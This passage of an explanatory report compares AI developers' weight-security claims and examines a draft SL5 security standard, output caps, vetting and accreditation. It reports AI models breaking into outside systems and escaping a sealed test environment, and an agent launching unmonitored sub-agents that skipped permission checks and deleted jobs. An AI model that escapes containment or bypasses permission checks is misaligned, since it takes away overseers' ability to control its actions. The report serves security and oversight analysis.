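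These are real improvements if Anthropic describes them accurately. They also suggest that nearly a year after May 2025, when Anthropic began treating ASL-3 as met, at least some of its clusters did not block outgoing traffic by default. A system can meet a standard and still lack a basic protection, particularly when the same company writes the standard and decides whether it has met it. METR is due to review Anthropic's incidents from this summer, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The review will cover how Anthropic and its partners contain models under test, and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the three incidents it reported on 30 July.

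### Misuse through an account and theft of a file

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were misusing its models. A few people at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then one of its strongest models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Next Web reports that nobody took any weights, reached customer data or broke into the core networks.

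This was a failure of access control rather than a theft of weights, because the contractors could no longer use the model once Anthropic closed the route. The incident therefore doesn't show that Anthropic fell below ASL-3's standard for weights, or below any RAND level. It would be closer to theft if the contractors collected enough answers to train an imitation of the model, which thezvi named as his main worry. Anthropic counts unauthorised collection as a successful attack of this kind if it yields roughly 10,000 or more conversations and makes another model clearly better at dangerous tasks.

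A larger failure on the same kind of platform also concerned use of the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors had about 133 million exchanges with Claude while the biological filters were off. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

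In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and nobody was monitoring any of them. According to ai.rud.is, staff found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

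None of these events involved stolen weights, but they make the absence of a known theft less reassuring. An outside tip exposed the contractors, visible damage exposed the agents, and the filters were off for eleven months. A careful thief would avoid causing visible damage or prompting a tip. Anthropic's separate alarms for large data transfers may well work better than the systems that failed here, but no outsider has published a test of them.

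### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels more directly than Anthropic does, but its framework recommends security levels without reporting what security the company has reached. If the company announced that a model had crossed a threshold and that the company had followed its framework, readers still couldn't tell whether the weights had the recommended protection or other security that the company judged adequate.

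Google DeepMind hasn't adopted RAND's control lists, so even if it plainly claimed to meet SL4, an assessor would have to ask for its argument that a state's standard operation would fail. Google runs its own data centres, so it may have fewer partners to vet than Anthropic, but it still has to be able to trust its staff and suppliers.

A customer who wants to know how well OpenAI guards GPT-6 Astra can't convert the company's "High" or "Critical" security standard into a RAND level. The customer would have to ask the questions that the official put to Norvane. They would also have to ask whether the controls were working when the model crossed the threshold or only by its release, because a thief can take a model while it is still in testing.

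OpenAI's framework includes third-party security audits, which could give it an advantage over Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's if the auditors examine the systems that hold the weights and can publish an unfavourable conclusion.

Anthropic says OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown flaw to escape from a sealed test environment. The escape bears on isolation, but it doesn't prove that anyone could have copied the weights, because the environment was there to contain a model. Still, a capable model now performs something like RAND's SL4 escape test whether or not anyone asks it to. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its test environments. Either company could publish how often such attempts succeed against the systems that hold its weights.

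The table sets out the position of each company.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Meets its own ASL-3 standard | Recommends SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on the capability | Sets its own "High" and "Critical" standards |
| Scope | Most non-state attackers, and insiders without access to systems that process weights | The goals of RAND's levels, not the control lists | Defined in its own terms, without a RAND level |
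| Evidence published | Ten controls, with caveats on six redacted | Short examples of measures for each level | Enough by the end of 2024 for two of the three points in Wang and colleagues' study |
| Outside check | METR examined other subjects; the Trust requested no review of the August report | The framework requires no outside confirmation of a level | The framework provides for third-party security audits |
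| Open question | Could staff at a cloud partner copy the weights? | Do the weights have the recommended protection, or other security that the company judged adequate? | Which attackers would each standard stop, and do the audits cover the weights? |

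## Turning a level into requirements an auditor can check

Two documents from 2026 each turn a RAND level into numbered requirements. In March the SL5 Task Force published part of a draft standard for SL5, and in August RAND published 262 controls for SL3. An auditor could already check many items in the SL5 draft, but it lets developers choose some of the most important values, including how fast data may leave the systems that hold the weights.

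### The task force and its aim

The task force started in March 2025 and belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. They also thank a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft. No developer appears to have announced adopting it.

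The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. (Its project web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months.) The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare. A developer can hire guards or change its login rules in six months, but it can't build a shielded data centre or get a new security feature into a chip in that time.

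The draft has 43 controls, as does a web version that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, which is still version 0.1. The complete standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, and later versions will explain how the two fit together. So a developer that met all 43 controls would not yet have shown that it meets SL5.

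### The architecture

RAND's 2024 list for SL5 included an isolated network but described it only in outline. The draft adds a second barrier inside that network. The outer SL5 Network has no outside connections, though it can link several sites. Within it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and only the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

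A researcher who wants to study how a model works inside can write her code on the SL5 Network, but somebody has to test it and sign it cryptographically before it can run in an enclave, where nobody may write code interactively. If the model proposes an experiment and writes the program, the program runs in a confined environment outside the enclave. This lets AI systems try out many ideas without putting unreviewed code next to the weights.

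The chips in an enclave have to protect the model even from the computers they are plugged into. Each chip blocks the main computer from accessing the part of the chip's memory that holds sensitive data, encrypts what it sends to other chips, and runs only signed code. The developer tests a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Only people at the top level may enter a protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. The areas follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms holding their most closely guarded information. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Shielded racks around the enclave's machines must weaken radio signals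 by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

The draft covers more than RAND's scale does, including tampering and disruption as well as theft, and it also extends to research, software and the models' inputs and outputs. But each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection, so an auditor can check how the developer protects those models but can't object that it left one out.

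### What an overlay gives an auditor

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Each control has a number and a short requirement, often with blanks for an organisation to fill in, and the overlay adds values and guidance for SL5. For instance, control SC-29 requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for certain components, but leaves the components blank. The draft fills in the encryption devices on links between sites, and requires at least two in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

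An auditor can check that by looking at the devices. The format also saves work. Auditors and many companies already know the catalogue, NIST publishes procedures for assessing its controls, and a developer that has met the ordinary version can reuse its evidence. Readers can also see what SL5 adds to the original text. If two developers follow the same overlay, an auditor can compare them control by control.

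The draft still leaves many of the blanks for each organisation to fill, though. For ten of the 43 controls, the main instruction is to apply NIST's existing guidance on supply chains. The table shows how much the requirements vary.

| Requirement in the draft | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|
| Two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites | Yes, they can inspect the devices |
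| Devices validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3 | Yes, they can look up the certificate |
| Fresh vetting every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs | Yes, they can read the records |
| Racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or an equivalent | Mostly, but "equivalent" needs judgement |
| Screening of outside data for hostile content | Only on whether it happens, since nobody has a reliable method |
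| A cap on outgoing data that makes theft of the weights infeasible | Only on whether there is a cap and what it is |

### The cap on outgoing data, from RAND to the draft

RAND's 2024 SL4 list included a cap built into the hardware, with 5 percent of the weights a year as an example. Its SL5 list set a fixed limit of 50 gigabytes a month on data leaving the isolated network. In the draft, the requirement becomes control SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent the unauthorised removal of information and to test its defences at intervals it chooses.

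Thiergart and colleagues also require the developer to use a physical limit on data leaving each enclave, which works even if nobody notices the theft. The developer sets the limit based on its own view of the threat and the model's size, so that stealing the weights is "infeasible within acceptable time scales". They don't specify the time scale or the interval between tests. If a model isn't much larger than the output it has to send, the developer needs other controls instead.

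Two auditors would agree on a good deal, since both could find the device that enforces the cap, measure the fastest rate it allows, and look for connections that bypass it. They could still disagree about whether that rate is low enough for a 2-terabyte file if they made different but defensible assumptions.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs | The whole 2 terabytes | 20 gigabytes, after the hundredfold compression that Brown found possible |
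| How long theft should take | One year | Five years |
| Highest acceptable rate | About 507 kilobits a second | About 1 kilobit a second |

Auditor A would accept a cap 500 times as high as auditor B would. A developer that set its cap at 100 kilobits a second would pass auditor A's audit and fail auditor B's. It would also have a strong reason to hire auditor A, because auditor B's limit of 1 kilobit a second allows only about 20 words of uncompressed text a second for everything the enclave produces.

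So the control as written isn't specific enough for auditors to reach consistent verdicts. RAND's cap of 50 gigabytes a month is much easier to check, but it protects some models far better than others. At that rate, a thief would need 40 months to take 2 terabytes but only 12 days to take 20 gigabytes. The task force could make the control easy to check and its protection more even by fixing the compression factor and the minimum time, and letting the cap depend on the size of the file. It would also need to say how auditors should treat encrypted drives. The draft lets staff use them to carry large transfers between enclaves, so a whole copy of the weights can leave an enclave without counting toward the cap.

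### Three open questions for a developer with several sites

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. A company can ask applicants to fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and for the most sensitive jobs it can interview people who know the applicant. But it can use only sources that are legally available to private employers. The task force thinks companies may need government help. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government must treat these companies' security as its own responsibility.

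Vetting gets harder with every extra site. Keeping two top-level people in a protected area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. That requires at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness, and three sites would need at least 27. The draft also leaves open how to vet foreign staff to an equivalent standard and whether state laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it calls for, so people doing the same job might face different checks at different sites.

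Hostile data is a harder problem. An attacker could plant text on a public website that gives a model a hidden flaw if a developer trains on it. Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

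Human review helps only if there isn't too much to read. Suppose a developer collects 10 trillion tokens of text and the screening software flags one in 100,000. That leaves 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which would take one person about 830 working days to read at 90,000 words a day. The draft lets the developer review a sample instead, but this leaves some flagged text unread. If several sites train one model together, hostile data from the least careful site can affect the model at all of them, so every site has to screen to the same standard.

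It is still unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. The draft allows such links between the outer parts of the SL5 Network but forbids direct network connections between enclaves.

The ban would change how developers train models. Machines that train one model together normally exchange updates every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could train separately and combine their updates once a day by courier. The main obstacle is the day's wait, because each site works with an increasingly outdated model until the drives arrive. The amount of data is less of a problem, since a courier who delivers 2 terabytes a day moves an average of 185 megabits a second. If researchers can't make daily updates work, a developer that wants SL5 will have to train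 each model in one place, and it needs to know that before it chooses its sites, years before it has the model.

### Who accredits the facility

Accreditation is a formal decision that a facility meets the rules and may hold protected material. In the draft, the company's own chief security officer or the site manager makes this decision. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. The developer also chooses which models to protect and how long a theft should take, so it could set a weak requirement and then certify its own compliance.

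An independent accreditor would need the power to refuse to accredit a site, and developers would have to keep their most capable models out of any site it refused. The accreditor would also need written tests with pass marks, income that doesn't depend on whether a site passes, and the right to reinspect a site when it changes.

Access would be harder to arrange. The draft requires a company escort at all times for anyone without the company's top sensitivity level. An outside inspector would therefore be escorted by the people under inspection, unless the company agreed to vet the inspector itself. A separate body could vet inspectors for all developers, but it would have to protect what the inspectors learned, because a list of the weaknesses at every SL5 site would be very valuable to a spy.

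The US Defense Department already runs a similar scheme, CMMC, for its contractors. According to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, a contractor seeking Level 3 must first be certified at Level 2, then implement 24 controls that NIST wrote with state-backed attackers in mind, and pass an assessment by a government centre. NIST also publishes procedures for assessing the controls. Some of these controls have blanks too, so an outsider can assess an overlay that doesn't fix every value. However, someone other than the company under assessment should set the values that decide the result.

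The same scheme shows how slowly official requirements change. In May 2026 NIST revised its controls and added 80 new ones, but CMMC still uses the version from February 2021 and won't adopt the revision until the department makes new rules. A five-year delay would be serious for AI developers, whose attackers are improving quickly.

IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Inspectors could learn there what a compliant site looks like before judging private ones.

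### Techniques that no cap can hold

Checks on the weights don't cover the techniques behind a model, which have their own five RAND levels, ISL1 to ISL5. In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Participants in their study rated several vectors that involve people, such as careless conversations, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

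The cap on outgoing data does not prevent this kind of loss. A 500-word explanation of a technique takes up about 3 kilobytes, so it could leave the enclave in 24 seconds even under auditor B's cap of 1 kilobit a second. An employee could also remember the explanation and walk out with it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that improvements in these techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate held, a rival with techniques two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power to match the leader, because two years covers three halvings. Stealing the leader's techniques would remove that disadvantage, even if the rival stole no weights.

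Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation rather than protecting a single file. This means dividing up information so that few people or machines hold a complete technique. At ISL3, a developer formally classifies its information and separates parts of its network. At the top two levels, it may also have to restrict remote work, travel and communication, which would change researchers' working lives much more than securing the weights does.

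The two kinds of protection depend on each other, since a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. The insight levels therefore add measures to a suitable level of weight security. They are also harder to audit, because an auditor can ask for a list of every copy of the weights and search for others, but nobody can list everything a company's researchers remember. The SL5 draft includes AI research among the assets it protects, and its isolated network makes files harder to steal. However, it has to rely on vetting, monitoring and confidentiality agreements to protect what people know.

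### Why SL5 came first, and what exists below it

The most detailed work on a standard began with SL5 in March 2026, although developers' frameworks mention SL2, SL3 and SL4. The SL5 Task Force started there because SL5 will take a long time to reach. It says on its web page that, unless something changes, developers will probably be able to automate AI research before they reach SL5. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo for a national programme, makes a similar case for having the option of SL5 ready in case it becomes strategically important.

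This is a good argument for starting some of the work early, but a weaker one for leaving the other levels until later. RAND's experts disagreed much less about SL3 than about SL5, so an SL3 text should have been easier to write. Officials could have used it to check claims that companies may make now.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) filled part of the gap in August. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from the same NIST catalogue, against 31 attack vectors. RAND designed the controls for developers to introduce in stages within six to 12 months. This makes SL3 a practical target for a developer that has to improve its security soon, and the shared catalogue should make the later move to SL5 easier.

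The new text also gives "SL3" another possible meaning. At SL3, the 2024 list added about 40 controls to those of the lower levels, and under RAND's 2024 scores a developer needed defences against 29 vectors by that level. The new framework therefore isn't simply a longer copy of the old one. A developer that claims SL3 should now specify whether it means the goal, the 2024 list or the 2026 controls.

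| Level | Most detailed text | What an auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | RAND's 2024 list | Broad measures, some with numbers |
| SL3 | RAND's 2026 framework | 262 controls based on NIST's catalogue |
| SL4 | RAND's 2024 list | Broad measures, some of which RAND said needed more research |
| SL5 | Task force draft 0.1 | 43 controls, for long preparations only |

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also offers a design for one kind of SL5 site, a data centre that runs trained models and is divided into strictly separated parts, connected by devices that let data pass in only one direction. It addresses how to serve users at SL5, which the task force's draft largely sets aside. NIST is working on its own overlays for AI systems, which may cover model weights, but it hasn't tied them to RAND's levels.

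No comparable text for SL4 appears to exist, although Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend about that level for AI that automates research. An auditor can't simply add the SL5 draft to the SL3 controls, because SL4 is meant to withstand much cheaper operations than SL5, and some of the SL5 measures would be excessive. Somebody would have to go through them one by one and decide, for example, whether a state's routine operation is likely enough to pick up radio signals that every rack should be shielded.
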